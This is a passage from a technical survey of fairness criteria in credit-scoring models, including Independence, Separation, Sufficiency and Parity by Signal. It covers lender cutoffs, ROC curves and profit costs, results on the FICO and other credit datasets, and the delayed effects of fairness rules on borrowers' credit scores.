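| True chance of repaying | Share of favoured group | Share of disadvantaged group | Approved with a 70% cutoff, both groups | Approved under Separation, favoured | Approved under Separation, disadvantaged |
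|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 20% | All | All | All |
| 85% | 40% | 20% | All | 91% | All |
| 70% | 10% | 30% | All | None | All |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | None | None | 4% |

With the 70% cutoff, two people with the same chance of repaying always get the same decision. But the lender approves 95% of repayers in the favoured group and 83% in the disadvantaged group. Among defaulters, it approves 65% and 42% respectively. These gaps arise because the disadvantaged group has more people with a low chance of repaying, some of whom repay anyway. To close the gaps, the lender has to turn away favoured applicants with a 70% chance of repaying while approving disadvantaged applicants with the same chance.

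Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the point at which the decision changes, here a 70% chance. They argue that most legal and economic ideas of fairness are about whether everybody faces the same standard at that point. Error rates are averages that include many people far from the margin. If the spread of risk differs between groups, as it usually will, error rates will typically differ even under a single standard. We therefore cannot tell from a gap in error rates whether a lender is discriminating. Researchers had long known of this problem from tests for discrimination in human decisions.

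A model that predicts each applicant's true chance of repaying satisfies Sufficiency, as Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) prove in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. They use this result to argue that the choice between Independence and Sufficiency depends on which influences of race a lender may use, a question that US law treats as one of business necessity. An influence that is not allowed should have no effect on the prediction, while one that is allowed should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome.

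In the bell-curve example with accurate ratings, race affects repayment only through the rating, and average repayment differs by 2 between the groups. The average predictions should therefore differ by 2 if the lender may use the rating, and by 0 if it may not. Under Separation they differ by 1.2, which fits neither case.

### Comparing applicants by signal

If repayment is an imperfect record of the signal, one solution is to compare people who have the same signal. Baer and colleagues call this Parity by Signal. Writing θ (theta) for the signal, the condition is:

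R ⊥ A | θ

They relate it to the principle of Dwork and colleagues that similar people should get similar treatment, with the signal as the measure of similarity. A prediction equal to the signal always passes.

In the invented population, rules based on credit rating or interest rate satisfy Parity by Signal and rules based on hair colour don't, as one might have expected of Separation. The four possible chances of repaying are all different, so a person's chance reveals both her credit rating and her interest rate. Among people with the same chance, a rule based on either feature therefore treats both groups alike. Hair colour still reveals race among these people, so a rule based on it treats the groups differently.

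This result depends on the numbers. Suppose that people with a high rating and a high interest rate had an 80% chance of repaying, as did people with a low rating and a low interest rate. Among people with that chance of repaying, 80% of the favoured group would have a high rating, compared with 40% of the disadvantaged group. Neither the rating nor the interest rate would then pass on its own.

Parity by Signal is also very lenient towards a lender that knows little. If the lender knows only an applicant's race, the signal is the group's base rate, which in this population is 83% for the favoured group and 69% for the disadvantaged group. Everyone with the same signal then belongs to the same group, so there are no applicants to compare across groups and every lending rule passes. With a 70% cutoff, the lender would approve every favoured applicant and refuse every disadvantaged one, including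 those whose credit ratings would have shown a 95% chance of repaying. A single standard at the margin would also allow this. Separation forbids it because the lender would approve all repayers in one group and none in the other.

Baer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody generally knows the signal. They suggest replacing it with another prediction, S, that seems more accurate than the one being examined. They count a study of police searches by Camelia Simoiu and colleagues as a test of this kind. Simoiu and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to be carrying contraband, and tested whether officers required a lower probability before searching people of some races than others.

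In lending, Coots and colleagues similarly compared a model that excluded race and gender with a slightly more accurate one that included them. If S predicts badly for one group, a lender whose model makes the same mistakes can still pass such a test.

### Arguments for keeping Separation

Hardt and colleagues point out that Separation permits a perfect prediction, whereas Independence does not. This is a fair criticism of Independence but a weak defence of Separation in lending. Baer and colleagues note that the best prediction a lender can make is the signal, and Separation generally prohibits that prediction. The defence works better for tasks such as medical diagnosis, where a good enough test might be nearly perfect.

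Hardt and colleagues also argue that Separation shifts the burden of uncertainty to the lender, who then has a reason to collect better data. Lenders benefit from better data even without a fairness criterion, so the question is whether Separation strengthens that incentive.

In the bell-curve example it does. Suppose the lender finds new information, unrelated to race, that explains half the variation it had attributed to chance. Its mean squared errors change as follows.

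| Criterion | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separation | 1.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Independence | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The lender gains about 30% more from this information under Separation than under Independence or with no criterion, because the information makes repayment more predictable and so reduces the correction that Separation requires.

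This argument succeeds where better data exist, but it has less force where defaults result from illness or job loss after the loan begins, since more application data will not predict most of these. Applicants also bear part of the burden. Under Separation, the favoured applicant rated 2 gets a prediction of 1.4, although she will repay 2 on average, and she cannot improve the lender's data.

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) recommends Separation because lenders' two kinds of mistake harm applicants differently. A creditworthy applicant who is refused misses an opportunity, while one who gets a loan and defaults is left with debt and worse access to credit, which can be the greater harm. If the disadvantaged group repays less often, equal approval rates can lead more of its members into default and widen the financial gap between the groups. Separation accounts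 for both kinds of mistake and allows approval rates to differ.

They add that it would be the wrong criterion if applicants always preferred the same decision, as college applicants do. They also reject Sufficiency, partly because it lets a lender refuse a larger share of the applicants who would repay in one group than in the other.

The argument about harm counts against Independence and is a good reason to look at defaults as well as approvals, but it does not show that error rates should be equal across groups. Suppose a default harms a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps her. A loan then benefits her on average if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In the population with four levels of risk, the lender should therefore approve everyone whose chance of repaying is 70% or more and refuse everyone whose chance is 40%.

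This rule uses a single cutoff, which violates Separation. The rule that satisfies Separation refuses favoured applicants who would benefit from a loan and approves a few disadvantaged applicants whom a loan would probably harm. Separation can therefore prevent a lender from weighing the two harms correctly.

Separation's practical advantage over Parity by Signal is that repayment is observable and the signal is not. An auditor with records of group, decision and repayment can calculate error rates without relying on anyone's estimate of risk. This is a good reason to measure error rates, but not to force them to be equal. Hardt and colleagues similarly propose using their criterion to find problems that need further investigation. They do not treat a violation as proof of unfairness, or compliance as proof of fairness.

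An investigator would have to look for information that would change the lender's decisions, as the two lenders with a 70% cutoff show. One lender knows only race and the other knows everyone's true chance of repaying, but both approve a larger share of repayers in the favoured group. If the investigator adds credit ratings and interest rates to the first lender's model, it shows that 40% of the disadvantaged group have at least an 85% chance of repaying, and the lender has refused them all. The same information would not change any of the second lender's decisions.

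## From score to approval: cutoffs and the cost to lenders

The 70% cutoff in the last example was arbitrary. A lender that wants the most profit works out its cutoff from what it gains on a repaid loan, G, and what it loses on a default, L. If an applicant repays with probability p, the loan is worth making when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Rearranging gives the cutoff:

p > L / (L + G)

If one default cancels the gain on two repaid loans, the lender should approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 67%. Real lenders often need a higher cutoff. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), estimates that a typical prime credit-card lender may need six good accounts to make up for one default, and a subprime lender about three. Those ratios give cutoffs of 86% and 75%.

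The formula doesn't include the applicant's group. If the predicted chances are accurate in every group, a lender earns the most by using one cutoff for everybody, and it earns less if it departs from that cutoff to satisfy a fairness criterion.

### The ROC curve

As a lender loosens its cutoff, it approves more repayers and more defaulters. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of defaulters approved (the false positive rate) on the horizontal axis and the share of repayers approved (the true positive rate) on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the lender approves nobody, and ends at the top right, where it approves everybody. The AUC is the area under this curve.

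Each group has its own curve. In the invented population with four levels of risk, the curves pass through these points.

| Lowest chance of repaying that the lender accepts | FPR, favoured | TPR, favoured | FPR, disadvantaged | TPR, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12% | 46% | 3% | 28% |
| 85% | 47% | 87% | 13% | 52% |
| 70% | 65% | 95% | 42% | 83% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

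The lender can reach points between two rows by approving some of the applicants at one level at random.

A higher curve means the lender can tell repayers from defaulters more reliably in that group. Here the curves cross. If the lender approves 12% of defaulters, it can approve 49% of repayers in the disadvantaged group but only 46% in the favoured group. If it approves 65% of defaulters, it can approve 95% of repayers in the favoured group but only 89% in the disadvantaged group.

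For a group with base rate b, the profit per applicant is:

profit = G × b × TPR − L × (1 − b) × FPR

The lender should keep loosening the cutoff as long as the profit from the extra borrowers who repay exceeds the loss from the extra borrowers who default. If the predictions are accurate, the best cutoff is the same chance of repaying in every group, although it falls at a different point on each group's curve.

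### What each criterion does to the cutoffs

Independence requires the same approval rate in both groups. For each group, the points with a given approval rate form one of the straight lines that Bargh and colleagues drew, and the lender chooses the point where this line meets the group's curve. The lender therefore approves the lowest-risk applicants in each group, and only the cutoffs differ between groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender also chooses a point on each group's curve, but the two points are at the same height because the true positive rates must be equal.

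Separation is more demanding because both groups have to be at the same point. If one group's curve is higher there, the lender has to bring that group down to the lower curve by making less accurate decisions about its members. Hardt and colleagues do this with two cutoffs. The lender approves everyone above the upper cutoff, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random in between.

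A lender doesn't need randomness if the groups' curves coincide. The curves coincide for the two lenders with identical figures, so they need only set a cutoff two points higher for the favoured group. A lender can also avoid randomness by operating where two curves cross, but that point may be unprofitable.

The next table shows the maximum profit a lender can earn from the invented population under each rule. Each group has 100 applicants, and the gain on one repaid loan is 1. The percentages are shares of the maximum profit with no fairness criterion.

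| Rule | One default cancels two repaid loans | One default cancels four repaid loans |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 88.0 | 60.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 84.8 (96%) | 51.6 (86%) |
| Separation | 84.2 (96%) | 47.0 (78%) |
| Independence | 81.5 (93%) | 50.0 (83%) |

When one default loses as much as two repaid loans earn, a lender under no fairness criterion approves 90 favoured and 70 disadvantaged applicants. Independence makes it refuse 20 of the favoured applicants it would otherwise approve. Separation costs the lender less, because the two groups' ROC curves cross close to the error rates it would choose anyway.

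When one default wipes out the profit from four repaid loans, Separation costs the lender more than Independence. With no criterion, the lender approves 80 favoured and 40 disadvantaged applicants. Under Independence it approves 40 from each group. Under Separation it approves 40 favoured applicants and only 35 disadvantaged ones. The favoured group's curve is lower at this point, so the lender has to decide less accurately about the disadvantaged group. It could, for example, approve all the disadvantaged applicants with a 95% chance of repaying, 64% of those with an 85% chance and 8% of those with a 70% chance. Some disadvantaged applicants would then be rejected while others in their group who are less likely to repay are approved.

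A lender doesn't have to retrain its model to reach these points. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is the best possible estimate of the chance of repaying, given the features and the group, then adjusting it afterwards yields the best rule that satisfies Separation. If the score is close to the best one, the added loss is at most 2√2 times the distance between them, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To measure the distance, they compare the shares of each group's repayers that the two scores place above a cutoff, do the same for defaulters, and take the largest difference. This doesn't contradict the example from Woodworth and colleagues in which adjustment left a lender guessing, because that lender adjusted yes-or-no decisions, which carry less information than a score.

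### Credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues estimated these costs with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had analysed in a report to Congress. They call them FICO scores, although the credit bureau TransUnion produced this version. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the protected attribute is race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). They count a person as a defaulter if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

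Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, and 82% of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that a lender breaks even on a borrower with an 82% chance of not defaulting, which means one default loses as much as about 4.6 good loans earn. The table gives the profit under each rule, first as a share of the maximum and then as a share of what a race-blind lender earns.

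| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Share of race-blind profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each race | 100% | 101% |
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 93% |
| Separation | 80.2% | 81% |
| Independence | 69.8% | 70% |

The most profitable cutoff differed by race because people with the same score defaulted at different rates in different groups. Using a single cutoff for everyone cost the lender less than 1% of its profit, but Black applicants who would not default were then much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under Independence, Black applicants who would not default were more likely to qualify than the other two groups.

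Separation cost nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people, who were also the largest group. Equal opportunity lets the lender benefit from that accuracy. Separation requires the lender to treat every group as if the scores were as inaccurate for it as they are for the worst-predicted group. The lender then becomes more cautious, so people of every race who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

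Hardt and colleagues see Separation as giving lenders an incentive to collect better data. Poor predictions about a small group strengthen that incentive because they reduce what the lender earns on everybody, so the loss is not proportional to the group's size.

These percentages are not estimates of the cost to a lender today. The data are old, and the outcome is default on any account, which is far more common than default on a new loan. At a score of 620, the default rates were about 18% on any account and 2% on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the difference between Separation and equal opportunity more clearly. The criteria could also rank differently at another break-even point, as they did in the invented population.

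Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, used the FICO statistics for only the Black and white groups to measure how much Sufficiency lowers accuracy. The most accurate decisions were right 88.2% of the time, but 91% of the white applicants predicted to repay did so, compared with 79% of the Black applicants. Making predictions equally reliable in both groups, as Sufficiency requires, lowered accuracy to 86.8%.

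The best rule again needed randomness, this time for the white group. A score can satisfy Sufficiency even when the decisions a lender makes by applying one cutoff to it do not. This cannot happen with Independence or Separation. The loss of 1.4 percentage points in accuracy can't be compared with the profit figures, because accuracy gives equal weight to approving a loan that defaults and refusing one that would have been repaid.

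### Eight methods on seven credit datasets

Kozodoi and colleagues compared eight ways of making a lending model fairer. Their seven datasets range from 1,000 to 307,511 loan records and include German, Taiwanese, British and Benelux borrowers. The protected attribute is age, and the disadvantaged group is people under 25, who make up between 2% and 20% of each dataset.

Some of the methods change the training data, some change how the model learns, and some adjust a finished model's output. The table gives the average change from an unconstrained model.

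| Method | How it works | Profit | Independence gap | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the training data so that group and repayment are unrelated | −23% | 66% smaller | 61% smaller |
| Disparate impact remover | Gives both groups similar distributions of features | −11% | 5% smaller | 5% smaller |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that are related to group | −4% | 12% smaller | 9% smaller |
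| Adversarial debiasing | Penalises predictions from which a second model can guess group | −14% | 9% smaller | 3% smaller |
| Meta fair algorithm | Limits the ratio between the groups' rates | −7% | 7% larger | 21% larger |
| Reject-option classification | Settles uncertain cases in the disadvantaged group's favour | −31% | 75% smaller | 75% smaller |
| Equalized-odds processor | Adjusts decisions as Hardt and colleagues propose | −60% | 26% smaller | 11% larger |
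| Platt scaling by group | Recalibrates the score within each group | −27% | 85% larger | 108% larger |

The equalized-odds processor is designed to satisfy Separation, yet on average it made violations worse. It narrowed the gap on four datasets, most of all on data from a 2010 competition, where the gap fell from 41 percentage points to 4. On the Taiwanese data, the gap rose from 9 points to 19, and the lender's profit became a loss. In another dataset where the gap widened, only 2% of the borrowers were under 25. Rates for such a small group are hard to estimate, so an adjustment that works on one sample may fail on the next.

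The 4% cost of the prejudice remover is also uncertain. This method earned more than the average unconstrained model on five of the seven datasets. That average covers four kinds of model, some weaker than others, while the prejudice remover is a separate model. Part of the difference in profit may therefore come from the choice of model rather than the fairness penalty.

Kozodoi and colleagues also plotted the most profitable result at each level of the Separation gap. Reducing the gap to below 20 percentage points cost about 5% of profit on average, while closing it completely cost more than 35%. This fits the rising cost that Xu proved and the bell-curve example illustrated. But 20 points is a lenient target, since the average unconstrained model already met it on three of the seven datasets.

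The profit formula makes these percentages hard to apply to a real lender. It counts a gain of about 27 cents per euro on a repaid loan and an average loss of 27.5 cents on a default. It also subtracts 27 cents per euro when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, which counts the missed gain twice because a refused loan already earns nothing. Under this formula, the lender maximizes profit by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is above 34%.

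On the British data, where 4% of borrowers defaulted, approving everybody would earn about 24 cents per euro by this formula. The unconstrained models earned 1.8 cents, at an approval rate of 55%. On all seven datasets, approving everybody would earn more than the highest reported profit. By this formula, then, the models seem to refuse far too many people. The profit figures are more useful for comparing the eight methods than for estimating what fairness would cost.

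### Why the gaps shrink together

Across all these models, departures from Independence and Separation had a rank correlation of 0.95, so a model that did well on one criterion almost always did well on the other. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that an analyst needs to monitor only one of the two criteria, and they prefer Separation because it accounts for the different harms of refusal and default.

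This seems to contradict the proof that no useful model can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ. The formula for approval rates resolves the conflict. The gap between two groups' approval rates is:

approval gap = b × TPR gap + (1 − b) × FPR gap + (TPR − FPR) × base-rate gap

Here b is one group's base rate, and TPR − FPR is calculated for the other group. Kozodoi and colleagues measure Separation as half the TPR gap plus half the FPR gap, ignoring the sign of the total. So both measures are mostly weighted sums of the same two gaps. If a model approves young repayers and young defaulters less often than older ones, lowering the cutoff for young people reduces both measures.

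Only the last term makes the criteria conflict, and it can be small. If the base rates are 80% and 75%, and the model approves 70% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, the term is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points. A lender whose gaps are around 30 points can make a lot of progress on both criteria before it has to choose between them. For the 200 French applicants, the term is 24 points, so the lender has to choose much sooner.

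The correlation therefore comes from models that are far from satisfying either criterion, and from data in which the two criteria probably conflict only mildly. The correlation might be weaker for an attribute with a larger gap in base rates.

The measure of Separation also has a flaw that could inflate the agreement. It adds the two gaps before taking the absolute value, so gaps with opposite signs can cancel, as they can in the "equalized correlations" of Woodworth and colleagues.

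### Separate cutoffs by neighbourhood income

Meursault and colleagues found a much lower cost for a more modest goal. They used US credit-bureau records from 2000 to 2021 to compare people in lower-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. A neighbourhood counts as lower-income if its median income is below 80% of that of its metropolitan area, or of its state if it is outside a metropolitan area.

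The researchers predicted who would fall 90 days behind on any account within two years, using a traditional statistical model and a newer one, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Neither model took location as an input, and both predicted less well in lower-income neighbourhoods. The researchers assumed that one default cancels the profit from four repaid loans, so a lender breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying.

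With a single cutoff on the XGBoost score, the lender approved 91% of repayers in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% in lower-income ones in the most recent data. Meursault and colleagues closed this gap by lowering the cutoff in lower-income neighbourhoods only, which cost about 0.6% of profit over the whole period.

That was less than the lender gained by switching to XGBoost. On a scale where the highest profit is 1,000, the lender earned just under 990 with the traditional model and one cutoff, and just under 995 with XGBoost and equal true positive rates. Meursault and colleagues suggest introducing the two changes together, so that both fairness and profit improve. This may make equal true positive rates easier for a lender to accept, but it doesn't reduce the profit given up for fairness, because the lender could adopt XGBoost and keep the single cutoff.

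The 0.6% is the cost of equal opportunity alone, which requires only equal true positive rates. Separation also requires the lender to approve the same share of defaulters in each group. At any given cutoff, the lender already approved a larger share of defaulters in lower-income neighbourhoods, and lowering the cutoff there to equalize true positive rates widens that gap.

The study reports a loss in lower-income neighbourhoods, but its figures there imply a gain and need checking. Approved repayers rise from 58.6% to 68.2% of the population, and approved defaulters from 2.3% to 4.1%. If one default cancels the profit from four repaid loans, that change would increase profit by the equivalent of 2.4 repaid loans per 100 people (9.6 − 4 × 1.8).

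### Neutralizing one feature

A lender can also keep the cutoff and change how the model uses a feature. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, look for the features responsible for a gap between men and women. In a finished model, they give every applicant the same value of one feature and test whether the gap is still statistically significant. If the gap is no longer significant, that feature is a candidate for correction.

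They demonstrated this on 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women. Among the women, 35% defaulted, compared with 28% of the men. Most of the models passed the fairness tests once gender was removed as an input. But a decision tree with slightly different training settings failed almost all the tests, so a lender can create a gap between men and women through a technical choice that seems unrelated to gender.

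Six features of that tree were candidates, including credit history, savings and whether the applicant had a telephone registered. Treating everyone as having no telephone was enough to pass the tests, and the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Retraining the tree without a feature worked less well. It sometimes left the gap in place, because another feature took its place in the new tree. Removing the status of the applicant's bank account lowered the AUC to 0.673.

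Hurlin and colleagues measured the cost to the lender as twice the false positive rate plus the share of repayers refused. Because repayers outnumber defaulters 700 to 300 in these data, one bad loan counts as much as refusing 4.7 repayers. When they varied the weight on bad loans, the cost of the lender's mistakes rose by 11.5% to 14.5%, averaged over all the corrections that passed. With the original weights, however, giving everyone the same loan purpose reduced the cost by 8.7%.

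The correction could save money only because the original tree was not the best available for that measure of cost. The test is also easy to pass, because with only 310 women a large gap can still be statistically insignificant. Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested these models on the same people, but they repeated the exercise on the Taiwanese credit-card data with separate test data. There, giving everyone the same bill amount closed a statistically significant gap and raised the cost by 3%.

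The search finds the features that produce a gap, but it doesn't distinguish informative features from spurious ones. Credit history, a strong predictor of default, and the telephone, a weak one, were both candidates. The lender still has to decide which of them are reasonable to neutralize.

### Equal rates of predicted default at Lending Club

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested adjusted cutoffs on loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Narla drew a sample of 100,000 from 1.3 million loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. The data don't include race, so Narla grouped borrowers by income quartile.

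The more accurate of two models predicted default 2.8 times as often in the lowest income group as in the highest, although the actual default rate was only 1.4 times as high. Adjustment for Independence lowered the ratio of predictions to 0.97, but it did so by raising the share of borrowers predicted to default from less than 4% to about 40% in every income group. Only 20% of all borrowers defaulted, so if a lender refused everyone predicted to default, at least half of the people it refused would have repaid.

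Narla points out that the fairness constraint is not the only cause. The original model predicted default when the chance of it was above 50%, but the adjustment software maximized "balanced accuracy", which gives repayers and defaulters equal total weight. With a 20% default rate, this objective alone moves the cutoff to a 20% chance of default, the same break-even point that Meursault and colleagues used. A lender with that break-even point might refuse a large share of applicants even without a fairness criterion. Narla did not test the new objective by itself or report a figure for lost profit or accuracy.

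The adjustment reduced the largest difference between income groups in predicted default rates from only 2.4 percentage points to 1.8. With the other model, the difference barely changed, going from 1.8 points to 1.9. For US government-backed loans to farm businesses, adjustment widened the gap between types of business from 0.9 points to 3.1. Narla recommends measuring the gap before adjusting anything, and checking the result afterwards in groups large enough to give reliable rates.

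### Why the estimates differ

The FICO study and the Philadelphia Fed study are the easiest to compare because they define default in nearly the same way and assume nearly the same break-even chance of repayment, 82% and 80%. Yet equal opportunity cost about 7% of profit in the FICO study and 0.6% in the Philadelphia study. Most of the difference must come from the groups and the scores. The FICO study equalized rates across four racial groups that differed greatly, using one score from 2003. The Philadelphia study closed a gap of about six points between two kinds of neighbourhood, using a model with about 100 inputs.

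The effect of group size on cost depends on the fairness criterion. Lowering the cutoff for a small group to close a gap has a limited cost because few loans change. But to satisfy Separation, a lender must make less accurate decisions about everyone else when a small group has a low ROC curve. The equal-opportunity figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of Separation, even for the same lender.

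A lender's loss depends as much on the method used to meet a criterion as on the criterion itself. Kozodoi and colleagues used the same borrowers and profit formula throughout, but the average loss ranged from 4% to 60% across methods. Some of the methods that cost most also did least for fairness, so a large loss can mean that the lender chose a bad method. The cost of a criterion should be measured by the cheapest rule that satisfies it. Of these studies, only the FICO one calculates that cost for both Independence and Separation.

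Even that price depends on how much a lender loses on a default. In the invented population, with the same applicants and predictions, Separation cost less than Independence at one loss ratio and more at another. A lender can find out which is cheaper for its own loans by drawing each group's ROC curve and entering its own figures for G and L, if it knows its applicants' groups and whether they repaid.

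## What each criterion costs borrowers over time

A fairness criterion reduces a lender's profit, and it can also harm borrowers who are approved and then default. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model the effect on borrowers through changes in their credit scores. They assume that a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, while refusal has no effect on average. From this they calculate how one round of lending changes a group's average score.

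A loan raises a borrower's expected score if her chance of repaying, p, satisfies:

75 × p > 150 × (1 − p)

This means p must be above two-thirds. A lender that approves the safest applicants first will raise the group's average with its early loans. If it keeps lending, it reaches people whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds, and the average starts to fall. Liu and colleagues call this rise and fall the outcome curve.

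### One group's outcome curve

Of the 200 French applicants, 100 are in the disadvantaged group; 50 of them would repay and 50 would default. If the lender ranks these 100 perfectly, their average score changes as follows.

| Applicants approved | Repay | Default | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | +18.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | +37.5 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | +22.5 |
| 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
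| 80 | 50 | 30 | −7.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | −37.5 |

The group improves if the lender approves fewer than 75 people, stagnates at exactly 75 and declines above that. Liu and colleagues also define relative harm, in which a group does worse than it would with no fairness criterion. Without a criterion, the lender would approve the 50 repayers, so at 60 approvals the group still improves but suffers relative harm.

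Under Independence, the lender can't approve exactly the people who would repay, as it can under Separation and equal opportunity. It must approve both groups at the same rate, and the most profitable rate depends on their relative sizes. Suppose one default cancels the profit from four repaid loans. Above 50%, each extra percentage point of approvals adds one repayer per 100 favoured applicants and one defaulter per 100 disadvantaged applicants. This increases profit if favoured applicants outnumber disadvantaged ones by more than four to one. The lender then approves 80% of each group, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls by 7.5 points. If the ratio is below four to one, the lender approves 50% of each group, and the disadvantaged group gets the same loans as before.

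### Too many loans or too few

Liu and colleagues prove that a lender with no fairness criterion never causes decline if it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to benefit from a loan. For example, a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs an 80% chance of repayment, while the borrower needs only 67%, so the lender refuses some loans that would help borrowers. A fairness criterion can lead the lender to make some of those loans, but it can also lead it to lend below 67%, where loans hurt borrowers on average.

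Independence and equal opportunity can both lead a lender to make too many loans to a disadvantaged group when that group is small, because the lender loses less by making unprofitable loans to it than by refusing profitable loans to the larger group. Equal opportunity is the safer of the two if the groups' scores have the same spread around different averages and the chance of repaying rises steadily with the score. But Liu and colleagues found cases where equal opportunity helps and Independence harms, and cases where the reverse is true, so neither is always safer.

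Only equal opportunity can make the lender approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than it would without a fairness criterion. Suppose 30 of 100 disadvantaged applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 10% chance. Half of the favoured applicants have a 95% chance and half have a 70% chance. A lender that requires at least an 80% chance approves only the applicants with a 95% chance. It therefore approves 80% of the disadvantaged applicants who would repay, but only 58% of the favoured applicants who would. If the groups are equal in size, the cheapest way for the lender to equalise these rates is to refuse eight or nine of the 30 best disadvantaged applicants. The disadvantaged group's average gain then falls from 19 points to 14. This can happen when a disadvantaged group is sharply divided between very good and very bad risks.

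Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the 2003 FICO scores of Black and white people, setting the Black share of the population at 18%. When one default cost as much as four repaid loans earned, Independence led the lender to make so many loans to Black borrowers that their group's average score fell. Equal opportunity raised that average by about as much as lending with no criterion did. When one default cost as much as ten repaid loans earned, neither criterion lowered the average, because the lender was much more cautious with everyone.

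These results assume that the lender measures risk correctly. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, as in the example with racially biased ratings, it lends too little to the group under every rule. A criterion that increases lending to the group is then more likely to help.

### When a fairer policy does better later

Liu and colleagues compare borrowers before and after one round of lending. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study the next round, in which the lender applies the same cutoffs to people whose scores have changed because of its earlier decisions. They ask when a fairer policy does better than one that looked optimal beforehand, judging each policy by the population that results from it.

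Valdrighi and colleagues measure the burden on a group as either the share of its members who are refused or the share who are refused but would have repaid. A lender can try to reduce the burden on the worst-off group or to equalise the two groups' burdens. Equalising the first measure is Independence. Equalising the second is close to equal opportunity, which divides by the group's repayers instead of the whole group. Among the 200 French applicants, the model that satisfies Separation refuses eight repayers from the favoured group and five from the disadvantaged group, so the favoured group is worse off by the second measure.

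The main result concerns an applicant at the lender's break-even point. Suppose one default wipes out the profit from four repaid loans, so the lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose also that repaying this loan would raise her chance of repaying the next one to 85%. Approving her now earns nothing on average. If she repays, a second loan earns an average of 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 times the profit on a repaid loan. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. Approving her therefore adds 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 times the profit on a repaid loan to the lender's expected profit in the next round, while refusing her adds nothing.

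The same reasoning covers applicants slightly below break-even. If the lender aims to help the worst-off group, giving fairness zero or very little weight is therefore never the best policy in the next round. Some fairer policy is better for the lender or the worst-off group and no worse for the other. If the lender aims to equalise the groups, it may also refuse more applicants from the favoured group. The result then holds only if the lender gains more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the favoured one, and if the disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the favoured one.

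Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the FICO data. They counted all refusals as the burden and assumed that one default costs as much as five repaid loans earn. They aimed to help the worst-off group, varied how much a borrower gains by repaying, and found the smallest weight on fairness that produced a policy no other policy beat.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest unbeaten weight on fairness (0 to 1) | Cutoff for Black applicants |
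|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The most profitable cutoff beforehand was about 655. The cutoff for white applicants didn't change, but under Independence it rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight of 0.4. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so the profit lost on them exceeded the gain on Black applicants, and the lender did best by giving fairness no weight. The favourable result on these data therefore came from a policy of helping the worst-off group, which neither Independence nor Separation requires.

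The comparison also leaves out the first round's profits. Lending just below break-even loses little in that round, but a cutoff of 580 instead of 655 could lose a lot. A lender would want to add up both rounds before adopting the lower cutoff.

Valdrighi and colleagues also assume that refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. This affects whether a loan helps the borrower, but not the lender's results, because the lender refuses the same people again either way. Under this assumption, an applicant does better with a loan whenever her chance of repaying is above 44%, compared with 67% if refusal doesn't lower her score. Liu and colleagues consider the effect of a refused credit inquiry small beside that of a default, which favours the 67% threshold.

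### Better accuracy from worse borrowers

A lender that measures its success by accuracy can appear to improve because its borrowers do worse. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying a loan. Defaulting would lower her chance of repaying the next one to 10%, while repaying would leave it at 50%. If the lender refuses her, her chance stays at 50%, and its next prediction about her will be wrong half the time. If it approves her and she defaults, it can refuse her next time and be wrong only 10% of the time. Approving her therefore reduces the lender's expected error rate in the next round from 50% to 30%, even though the loan could only leave her prospects unchanged or make them worse.

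Valdrighi and colleagues produced this effect on the FICO data by assuming that scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy improved, but its profit did not.

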